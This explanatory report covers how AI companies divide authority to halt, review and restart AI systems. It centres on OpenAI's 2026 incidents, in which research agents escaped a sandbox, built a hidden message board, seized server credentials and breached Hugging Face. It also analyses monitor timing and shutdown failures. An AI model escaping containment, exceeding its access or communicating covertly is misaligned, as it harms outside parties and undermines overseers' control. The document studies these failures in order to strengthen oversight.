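# Who Halts, Reviews and Restarts an AI System: Dividing Duties Among Safety, Security, Operations and Governance Teams

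## What happens when an AI system is halted, and which teams take part?

An AI system consists of a trained model and the software, computers and staff that put it to work. Companies stop these systems for ordinary reasons such as maintenance, and sometimes because a system has leaked private data, helped a user do harm, or acted outside its task. A *halt* is any deliberate stop, from ending one user's session to pausing the training of a new model. Somebody then has to find out what went wrong before the *restart*, which is the decision to let the system run again, in full or with limits.

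Halting, reviewing and restarting an AI system is seldom one person's job. Safety staff, security staff, the engineers who run the system, and the executives and lawyers who answer for it all have a claim to take part, and they often want different things. The matter became pressing in July 2026, when models that the AI company OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI promised, among other fixes, to clarify "decision rights". A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision without anyone else's permission. OpenAI's list of such decisions includes pausing an activity, isolating a system and approving its return.

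### Kinds of halt

A model is essentially a large file of numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and inference uses them to produce answers. A company can load the same weights on many computers at once, and each loaded copy can serve many people. Some copies hold conversations, while others work as *agents*, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. "Stop the model" can therefore mean several things, listed here roughly from narrowest to widest.

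| Halt | What it interrupts | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| End one session | A single conversation or a single agent's task | Every other session on the same model |
| Stop one workload | A batch of related runs, such as one test | Other uses of the model |
| Disable a feature | One ability, such as web browsing, for all users | The model without that ability |
| Withdraw a model from users | All use by customers | The company's internal copies, and further training |
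| Roll back to an earlier version | Use of the newest version | The service, with the older version's behaviour |
| Pause a training run | The process that changes the weights | Models already in use |
| Lock the weights | All loading of the model, whether for use, testing or training | Other models, and any copy the company has overlooked |

The order is rough because some halts affect customers and others affect internal research. The company's own copies keep running after it withdraws a product, while a training pause doesn't affect customers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so withdrawing a product would not have stopped it. OpenAI stopped the active runs of one security test, then blocked that test everywhere, and within days shut down the whole family of research models and locked their weights. Six days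 after that shutdown, it found and stopped one more version that was still in use, which shows why a company needs a complete list of its own copies to carry out a wide halt.

The scope of a pause should also be stated, because anyone told only that OpenAI had paused training would assume a broader halt than the one reported. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had paused "some aspects" of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models meant for deployment, and the largest planned run remained on hold.

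Responders can also leave the model running but cut its access to the internet, passwords or tools. Restricting a system this way is usually less disruptive than halting it, but it relies on barriers that the system may already have bypassed.

### The stages of an incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident. The definition roughly covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that break the law or security rules. Some AI incidents fit this definition, but others don't. For example, a model can give a user lethal advice without any security breach. OpenAI concluded from its own case that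 agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

Both kinds of incident go through much the same stages, though the stages overlap and responders often have to return to earlier ones. Detection starts with a signal, which may be an alert from monitoring software, a user complaint or a call from another company, and someone has to judge whether it points to a real problem. If it does, the next stage is the stop, and whoever orders it has to decide how far it extends with the little information available in the first hour.

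Preserving evidence is urgent because stopping or repairing a system can destroy it. Investigators will want the logs, the model's inputs and outputs, its written reasoning if the system recorded it, and the exact version of the weights and settings used. Data held only in a computer's working memory is lost when the machine powers down. Responders also commonly wipe and reinstall a compromised machine, which removes the intruder's traces along with the intruder's foothold. When OpenAI took a compromised software server offline in early July 2026, it kept the server's storage.

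Investigators then have two questions to answer. The first is how the system was able to do what it did, such as which password it used or which software flaw it exploited. The second is why the model behaved that way and whether it would do so again elsewhere, which depends on how the model was trained. A company can patch the flaw in an afternoon and still be unable to answer the second question.

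A restart can be partial. OpenAI describes restarting one workload at a time, with conditions on the environment, network, prompts, monitoring and review. The later review examines people and procedures, for example why the alarm came late, or who saw the problem but lacked the authority to act.

NIST's 2012 guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and recovery took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they advise staff to share lessons as soon as they learn them. Their new model also separates "Respond" from "Recover", whereas the old one put containment and recovery in a single phase. This separation matters for AI because the engineer who contains a model may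 know enough to stop it but not enough to justify restarting it.

### Four functions and their incentives

Nelson and colleagues list many participants in an incident, including leadership, incident handlers, lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems. At an AI company, most of them fall under four functions: safety, security, operations and governance. Any of the four can err by ordering a *false stop*, a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, or by letting something harmful run.

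Equally careful people can disagree about which risk to take because the consequences fall on them differently. Let *p* be the probability that the behaviour is dangerous, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent and *C* the loss that the halt would cause. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the halt would cause a loss of 1 unit and prevent a harm of 100, stopping is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. By the same rule, a manager who bears the whole loss but would feel only a tenth of the harm stops only when the probability is above 10 percent.

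The safety team judges whether a model's behaviour and capabilities are acceptable. It includes alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They can tell a clumsy shortcut from a sign that training has gone wrong. The team is blamed for dangers it misses but gets no credit when a product ships on time, so it tends to halt systems unnecessarily and restart them late. However, a researcher who studies misbehaviour may want a strange run to continue, to see what happens.

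Security teams protect systems and data, and they detect and contain intrusions. They know networks, credentials and attackers, and they are used to acting at night. Their employers judge them by breaches prevented or quickly ended, so they are ready to disconnect a machine. They are more likely to err afterwards, by assuming that fixing a vulnerability has solved the problem. OpenAI's incident responders repaired the server that agents had taken over in early July 2026, but OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

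The operations team, which here includes infrastructure, product and research staff, runs the system day to day. It knows what depends on the system, what else a halt would bring down and how to bring everything back in the right order. Companies reward it for services that stay up, products that ship and training runs that finish. Each hour of a halt sets back that work, so the team tends to stop the system late and restart it early. It is very often the only team with the technical means to carry out the halt.

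Governance covers the people who set rules and answer for them: lawyers, compliance staff, risk committees and the board. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face incident, for instance, it said its board-level Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. Governance staff know what the law, the contracts and the company's own promises require. They succeed when they can defend a decision afterwards, which encourages them to rely on documents and meetings. This makes them slow, and they may approve a restart because the paperwork is complete. They are not reliably cautious either, since the executives among them also have to think about revenue.

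These leanings are inferred from what people in each job are rewarded for, and a good head of operations may still be the quickest person in the company to stop a bad run. The differences in knowledge are better supported. OpenAI found that recognising and responding to such behaviour can require alignment, safety and security teams to work together with the post-training team, which handles the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

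### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no one person or team can carry out and approve all of its steps. In most offices, for example, the employee who requests a payment does not approve it. If she could do both, she could pay herself, or pay a supplier twice without noticing. When a second person has to approve the payment, fraud requires two people to collude, and a mistake has to get past both of them.

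Computer scientists came to the idea of dividing control partly by studying locks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, includes "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing secure systems. If a mechanism needs two keys, different people or organisations can hold them, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with recognising in 1973 that this mattered for computers. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

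Separation of duties also came into computer security from bookkeeping. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that most discussion of computer security concerned secrecy, whereas a business that controls assets worries first about integrity, meaning whether its data are right. They drew their policy from commercial data processing, where separation of duties was a long-standing practice. In October 1987 a computing institute within the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's forerunner, co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

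Separation of duties is now control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. AC-5 directs an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to define access rights that support the separation. The access rights matter as much as the documentation, because a written rule does little if one engineer's account can perform every step. NIST says the purpose is to limit the abuse of authorised privileges and reduce the risk that someone could do deliberate harm without colluding with others. In one of its examples, the security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. NIST also warns that violations can span systems, because someone may hold rights in two systems that look harmless separately but together give control of the whole process.

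Much of this thinking is about dishonest insiders, but AI incidents more often involve honest people who judge badly under pressure. A second key-holder still helps, because she can catch accidents as well as fraud, but she has to judge independently. Two teams that read the same dashboard and fear the same deadline provide little more protection than one.

### Doing, deciding and answering for a decision

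A single act can involve several duties. Suppose a company stops a model at night. The safety lead on call consults a lawyer, who explains which customers have a right to be notified, but her advice does not bind him. He decides to halt the model, and an operations engineer enters the command. The chief executive is accountable for the halt and will have to explain it to the board and perhaps to a regulator. An *incident commander*, the one person who coordinates the response while it lasts, may arrange the calls between these people without having the right to make any of the decisions.

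Companies get into trouble when they don't state these roles. An engineer who can stop a run may believe she isn't allowed to, and an adviser may act as if he had a veto. Nelson and colleagues recommend that a response policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down systems. They say contracts with outside providers should state which operational decisions the provider may make, such as deactivating a service immediately. Accountability also depends on how a computer system assigns permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives them a "principal" and define it as the unit of accountability. If three engineers share one account, the log will show a command but not which engineer issued it.

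Once a company has separated these parts, it can assign them differently for the stop and the restart. Most of the other choices depend on whether stopping and restarting an AI system should need the same authority. The two-key lock is an argument for different rules, because a second key on the restart guards against a hasty return, while a second key on the stop lets either holder prevent a halt. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system refuse access unless someone has given permission, because a mistake then tends to end in a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed. Under this rule, a halted model would stay halted until somebody made the case for running it.

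Saltzer and Schroeder count denying legitimate users the use of a system as a form of sabotage, so the power to halt a system can be abused. A halt can also hurt people who rely on the service, and a demanding restart process makes a mistaken halt more disruptive. Staff may hesitate to halt a system at night if they know that restarting it will take two weeks of approvals.

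## Who decided what when OpenAI halted and restarted its models in 2026?

OpenAI halted and restarted its models several times between July and October 2026, and these are the best documented halts at any AI company. The first followed the incident in which agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes what the agents did and how staff responded, often giving times to the minute, so readers can compare what different groups knew when they made their decisions.

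The account comes from OpenAI itself. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the models' behaviour. But OpenAI chose how much to disclose about its staff. The account names no individuals and few teams, and it attributes many decisions only to "OpenAI", which could mean anyone from an on-call engineer to the chief executive.

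### June 27: responders let the test continue

In May 2026, while OpenAI was training new research models, agents that were meant to work alone began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The notes grew into a message board. Some agents also accessed the internet during tasks for which OpenAI had not allowed it. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of the unauthorized internet access in late May. The company doesn't identify the team, say whom it told, or mention a halt in response.

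A month later, on June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about port sweeps, which are scans of a network for machines that will accept a connection. Responders traced the scans to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

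That advice was less careless than it now looks. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so hacking alarms are normal, and the activity the responders saw was inside OpenAI's own research network. There is no sign that they knew how far the agents had got. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, and they kept using it until July 4. Even so, the responders had already found the message board and the route into the network, and stopping one test for a day would have caused little disruption.

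It is also unclear whether anyone made the decision. The on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI doesn't say who received it or whether anyone with authority over the test accepted it. The advice may have become the decision because nobody else made one.

### July 5 to 8: a repaired server and a quick restart

Heavy agent activity caused an outage on the package server late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, incident responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on July 6, they had blocked the weakness that gave the agents administrator rights and had a rebuilt server running. OpenAI reported the weakness to the server software's developer the same day.

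This was a fast and fairly thorough repair of a compromised machine. But the leaders in charge of detection and response lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI says these leaders were not aware at the time of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Both the team that saw the board in late May and the responders who investigated the June 27 alert knew about it. OpenAI does not explain why this information did not reach the leaders. The rebuild then cleared the board as a side effect, which removed the most visible sign of the agents' cooperation from the working server before the leaders had considered it.

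OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, without saying who approved the restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published alongside the technical report, gives the repairs as the only reason for restarting. At 00:06 UTC on July 8 an agent reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

The repairs closed particular routes but couldn't change what the model had learned. The agents that rebuilt the board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the stray internet access existed. Someone who understood the model's training and had heard about the observations in May might have asked whether the model had learned to look for such channels. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone with that knowledge taking part in the restart.

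### July 19 to 29: the halts widen

Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20.

The alert that led to this discovery came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as access keys, and took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so responders probably spent some of that time working out what to stop.

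The halts then widened over several days.

| Date | What OpenAI halted | Who acted, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | ExploitGym runs in progress | Incident responders, after an alert about OpenAI's own network |
| July 20 | All new ExploitGym runs, and at first all outbound network access from the research test environment | "OpenAI", after early findings linked its agents to Hugging Face |
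| By July 23 | All workloads using the family of research models behind most of the intrusion | Not stated |
| July 25 | All training and inference related to the main research model, and to models derived from it | Not stated |

OpenAI also paused a broader class of work immediately after the incident. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

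Security staff could justify the July 19 halt on their own, because it ended a test that was attacking the company. The halts of July 23 and 25 stopped other people's research, which normally requires more authority. OpenAI says teams across the company reported regularly to executives throughout the response, with help from outside lawyers and CrowdStrike. Executives may well have ordered the wider halts, but the company doesn't say so.

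The last two rows of the table also overlap. Staff had reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, yet two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model in that family. The second order may have targeted derived models, or the first shutdown may have been incomplete. Staff did miss the version they stopped on July 29, so whoever orders a wide halt needs someone to verify it, preferably someone other than the people who reported it complete.

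After this, OpenAI required each workload to meet its own conditions before restarting, whereas on July 7 repairing the server had been enough. It did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber tests to resume, even though it had no particular complaint about them.

### August: a training pause with two causes

The two-week pause that OpenAI announced on August 18 applied to *reinforcement learning* (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents often use real tools during this training, so an RL run can do damage and teach bad habits at the same time, and pausing it stops both. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main research model, it found that the agents' attempts to probe the systems around them had become more frequent as training went on. Some of those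 attempts had earned reward.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and because of Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in that incident. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and the policy required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

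The two reasons call for different kinds of decision. For Astra, OpenAI had decided in advance that a certain finding would trigger a slowdown, so the people running the evaluations only had to judge whether the evidence met the threshold. A rule like this protects them from having to argue about revenue or deadlines when the finding comes in. OpenAI describes no such threshold for the misbehaving research agents, and somebody had to judge that case individually.

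OpenAI was inconsistent about which reason for the pause mattered more. Forlini reported that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Forlini also called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety, although OpenAI had earlier paused a long-running internal model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated computer where it worked.

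OpenAI says it soon restored a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed workloads individually to decide which could safely resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new environments. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads and the largest planned RL run were still on hold. Staff were using smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. In a later post, OpenAI stressed that the pause had not halted all research.

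OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, two days after publishing its technical report, and announced the restart on September 1. It said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither the August 18 nor the September 1 post names the person, team or committee that approved a restart. The technical report mentions that OpenAI's standing safety committees reviewed the repairs, but this doesn't show that they approved a restart.

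Without knowing who approved the restart, outsiders can't tell whether the staff who wanted the run had to persuade anyone who didn't. This matters because delay was hurting OpenAI. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, and the company wrote of "great cost" to its research.

### The 30-minute rule and the promised decision rights

By August 18 OpenAI had a new rule for halts. It relies on automated monitors that examine a model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something worrying. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert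 is a false positive. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors detect a problem, if both steps take the full 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the inference it covers.

On June 27 the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt leads to a pause. If the rule works as intended, it will produce more false stops, which OpenAI has accepted in exchange for fewer dangerous runs that continue while people argue.

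The rule's effect depends on what staff count as a false positive. The June responders knew that agents in a hacking test had caused their alert. A team today might also treat a known cause as an explanation and close the alert as expected behaviour. The rule will help only if "false positive" means that nothing crossed a boundary, rather than that staff know the cause.

It is also unclear from OpenAI's published wording who prevails if the three teams disagree, for example if a research lead is sure that an alert is harmless and a security engineer is not. OpenAI says that paged responders "have the option" to end the relevant experiments, which suggests that any of them may act alone. But it expects "those teams" to pause the activity, and a duty shared by three teams can leave each waiting for the others.

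Several of the other changes that OpenAI described on August 26 were still plans.

| Measure | Status on August 26, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paging safety, security and research staff together for the most severe alerts | In force |
| Pausing the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of RL training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion | Required |
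| Ending a test automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
| A tool to find and halt tests across the whole company by type | In development |
| Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a concern | In development |
| A single protocol for responding to misaligned behaviour, within the existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Being added to the plan |
| A clearer list of the teams that must take part in a response | Promised |
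| Decision rights for pausing activity, isolating systems, imposing containment, notifying affected parties and approving restoration | Promised |

In its technical report, OpenAI lists the protocol and decision rights under the heading "Changes made" but describes them in the future tense. In its shorter account, it says it is strengthening its plan with clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". OpenAI had listed the decisions that needed an owner but had not named any owners.

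The unfinished measures bear most directly on the mistakes of June and July. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because the company tested its monitors on records of the incident. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning would also have given responders better evidence than a port-sweep alert did. But a page helps only if somebody then stops the run, and responders had already investigated an alert and found the message board on June 27, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and says in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

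### September 20: the rule meets a real alert

The new arrangements were tested on September 20, when an agent in a training run that should have had no live internet access got around the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes but that the automatic shutdown failed. According to OpenAI's incident report, as covered in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), there was then confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

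That is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for the most severe alerts. The press accounts don't give the alert's severity, so the 30-minute rule may not have formally applied. That would be odd, since an agent reaching the live internet from a closed environment seems a clear case of crossing a critical security boundary.

Detection worked this time and a person responded, but the halt was late. The automatic shutdown may have made matters worse, because staff who expect software to stop a dangerous run can assume that a run it hasn't stopped is safe. A company that automates a halt still has to make a particular person responsible for acting when the automation fails, and tell them how long to wait.

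After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. According to the restart conditions quoted by Business Standard, staff had to validate that the gap was closed and carry out further *red-teaming* (attacking one's own defences to find weaknesses). In July, the repair alone had been enough. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. In a statement quoted by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, without specifying who had to be confident. It added that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

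Press accounts disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, but Business Standard and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both give September 20, citing OpenAI's incident report. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), written on September 26, says it happened "just last weekend". According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI also said that training resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on September 20. NDTV's date may be missing a zero.

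But the wider pause may have lasted less than 11 days. OpenAI said it decided on this pause "subsequently", after stopping the single run, and Condon reported that the decision came hours after a company disclosure on Friday, September 25. If so, the pause lasted about six days, and OpenAI's other advanced models may have kept running for up to five days after one of them showed that the network controls could fail. Condon links the pause to that disclosure, which concerned agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites, but TechSpot notes that the incident report links it to the September 20 escape.

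OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on October 1. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, gives the company's fullest explanation. It describes offline training environments and a campaign in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked the new barriers. The Tribune, citing the company's statement, reported that these agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Staff fixed the weaknesses and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems before the restart. OpenAI said the campaign had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is narrower than saying no route exists, and it depends on people acting promptly when the monitors raise an alert.

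The evidence for this restart was much stronger than for the one on July 7, because staff had looked for weaknesses beyond the one that caused the halt. But OpenAI ran the campaign itself, and the public learned the results three weeks after training had resumed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a separate review, had not verified OpenAI's fixes to its production safeguards. Neither newspaper's report names the person or body that approved the October restart.

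## Who should be allowed to stop an AI system?

OpenAI's halt of September 20 came late, amid confusion about whether to stop the run. A company can avoid much of this delay by deciding beforehand who may stop a system without asking anyone. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, a commentary by the lawyer Arthur D. Sidney, argues that someone in each US agency should be able to halt an AI system, or narrow its use, without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. Sidney doesn't say how many people should have this power. Giving it to more people leaves fewer dangers unstopped but leads to more needless halts, so the right number depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

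### The stopping rule

Suppose an alarm goes off and an engineer has to decide whether to stop the system. By the rule given earlier, she should stop it when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* (earlier written *H*) is the harm if it is real and the system keeps running, and *C* is the loss she incurs by stopping the system, even if the alarm is false.

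Hypothetically, if a halt costs $50,000 and the harm would be $5 million, stopping the system is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1 percent. At 5 percent, letting it run costs $250,000 on average, five times as much as stopping it. If the probability of harm were just above 1 percent at every alarm, about 99 of every 100 stops would be false, but the company would still be slightly better off making all of them. A false stop is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment.

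The rule needs accurate inputs, but nobody on call at night can tell a probability of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. It also fails if *L* has no limit, because anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe can then justify a halt at any probability. If the company estimates *C* and *L* in advance for each kind of system, responders only have to judge whether the alarm is plausible enough to act on.

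Now suppose the engineer must first get approval, which takes two hours, and that a real danger would do $1 million of harm an hour for five hours if nobody halted the system. Assume too that the approver is always right, which favors asking first. A false alarm then costs nothing, but a real danger costs $2 million before the halt and $50,000 for the halt itself. If the probability of real danger is 5 percent, asking first costs $102,500 on average, about twice the cost of stopping at once. Asking is cheaper only when the probability is below about 2.4 percent.

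If the approver answers in six minutes instead, asking first is cheaper up to a probability of about 33 percent. So an engineer with a knowledgeable colleague at the next desk should usually ask that colleague first. But AI incidents often happen when nobody suitable is nearby, and the harm may not build up steadily. For example, an agent that copies a password may do most of the damage in the first minute.

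### What several independent stoppers achieve

Suppose three people watch the same system. Each misses a real danger 30 percent of the time and wrongly wants to stop the system in 2 percent of harmless situations. If their errors are independent, the rates of missed dangers and needless stops depend heavily on how many of them must agree to a stop.

| Who has to agree to a stop | Real dangers missed | Harmless situations stopped |
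|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 0.12% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.0008% |

In this example, three teams each have a 30 percent chance of missing a danger and a 2 percent chance of stopping the system by mistake, and their errors are independent. If any one team can stop the system, a danger gets through only when all three miss it, which has a 2.7 percent chance (0.3³). The chance of at least one false stop is about 5.9 percent (1 − 0.98³). Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false stops, but about two-thirds of dangers then get through.

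With the same invented costs, letting any one person stop the system is cheaper than requiring two, as long as more than about one situation in 325 is dangerous. The one-person rule catches another 18.9 percent of dangers, which saves about $936,000 per dangerous situation after subtracting the cost of the extra halts. But it also causes more false stops, which cost about $2,900 per harmless situation.

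The benefit of adding people shrinks quickly, while the risk of a false stop keeps rising. A fourth watcher reduces the share of missed dangers from 2.7 to 0.8 percent. With fifty watchers, the chance that at least one makes a false stop is about 64 percent. The calculation also overstates the benefit of large groups, since colleagues' errors are seldom fully independent.

Larger groups can make each member less attentive too. Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, warns of a "bystander effect", in which workers who notice something unsafe stay silent because they assume somebody else will act. If sharing the job raised each person's miss rate from 30 to 70 percent, three watchers would together miss 34 percent of dangers, more than the 30 percent one attentive person would miss alone. A company can let many people stop a system and still guard against this by making one named person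 on each shift responsible for doing so.

### How other industries grant the right

Everyone who works on an oil or gas platform in US federal waters has *stop work authority*. BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, made this a requirement in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Section 250.1930 of the current federal regulations (eCFR) gives all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the work must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, so a deckhand can order a stop without knowing how to shut down the equipment.

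Only the individual with *ultimate work authority* on the platform may restart work, after deciding that the danger does not exist or has passed. The decision must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable. Section 250.1931 requires operators to make sure everyone always knows who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities are working together, one individual must hold it over the whole operation.

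An AI company could copy this arrangement fairly directly, including separating the decision to stop from the act of stopping. But the motives differ, because a worker who stops a dangerous lift may be saving her own life, while a runaway agent often harms strangers, as it did Hugging Face. "Imminent risk" is also easier to recognise in a frayed cable than in a model's written reasoning, so AI staff need more concrete grounds for stopping.

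Toyota gives its factory workers a similar right, with a built-in delay. According to Toyota's *Andon*, a guide to its production system, any worker who sees a threat to vehicle quality may pull a cord to stop the line. The cord lights up a signboard, or *andon*, that shows where the problem is. In reply to a reader's question, Toyota explained that the pull alerts a team leader, who has a limited time to solve the problem before the line stops. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, calls this a "fixed-position stop" because the line keeps moving until the product reaches a set point.

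The worker doesn't need the team leader's permission, because the line stops unless somebody resolves the problem. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same default. A car factory can safely let the line run for a moment, because a badly fitted door does no more harm on its way to the next marker, but an agent can do a lot in that time. An AI company can therefore allow a grace period for a drop in answer quality, but should immediately stop an agent that may be attacking something.

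Algorithmic trading is closer to AI in speed, because trading software can lose money before its owners have time to confer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), published as Regulation 2017/589, requires investment firms to have "kill functionality". Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, a firm would have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm.

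The regulation lets the firm choose who holds the kill function. However, Article 1 separates trading desks from risk control and compliance, and Article 2 requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the function or to be in contact at all times with those who do. Firms must also test how staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. These provisions help a compliance officer who sees trouble at night, but direct access is safer because an officer without it might reach a trader and still be unable to overrule him.

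The kill function also leaves completed trades in place. Similarly, halting an agent prevents further actions but does not undo the messages it has sent or the passwords it has copied, so the order to stop should come with prompt calls to anyone outside the company who needs to protect themselves.

### False stops and alarm fatigue

A low threshold for stopping causes many false stops, and people get tired of them. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95 percent of dangerous runs and 2 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 95 dangerous runs and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4.5 percent of alarms would be real. That is still well above the 1 percent threshold, so the engineer should stop the run every time. But after twenty false alarms in a row, she may well start closing them without reading them.

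Hospitals already have a problem with excessive alarms. According to *High-Reliability Health Care*, monitors and pumps can sound several hundred alarms per patient per day, and perhaps 85 to 99 percent of them do not signal clinical danger. Staff respond by ignoring the alarms, turning them down until nobody can hear them, or resetting them to unsafe levels. A voluntary reporting programme recorded 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and June 2012. Voluntary reports can't show how common such events are, but they show that the workarounds have consequences.

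Some causes are mundane, such as bad settings, faulty equipment, devices that don't work well together and gaps in staff training. An AI company can fix similar problems by merging duplicate alerts and retiring monitors that never find anything. It should be slower to raise the threshold of a monitor that is often wrong but occasionally catches something serious.

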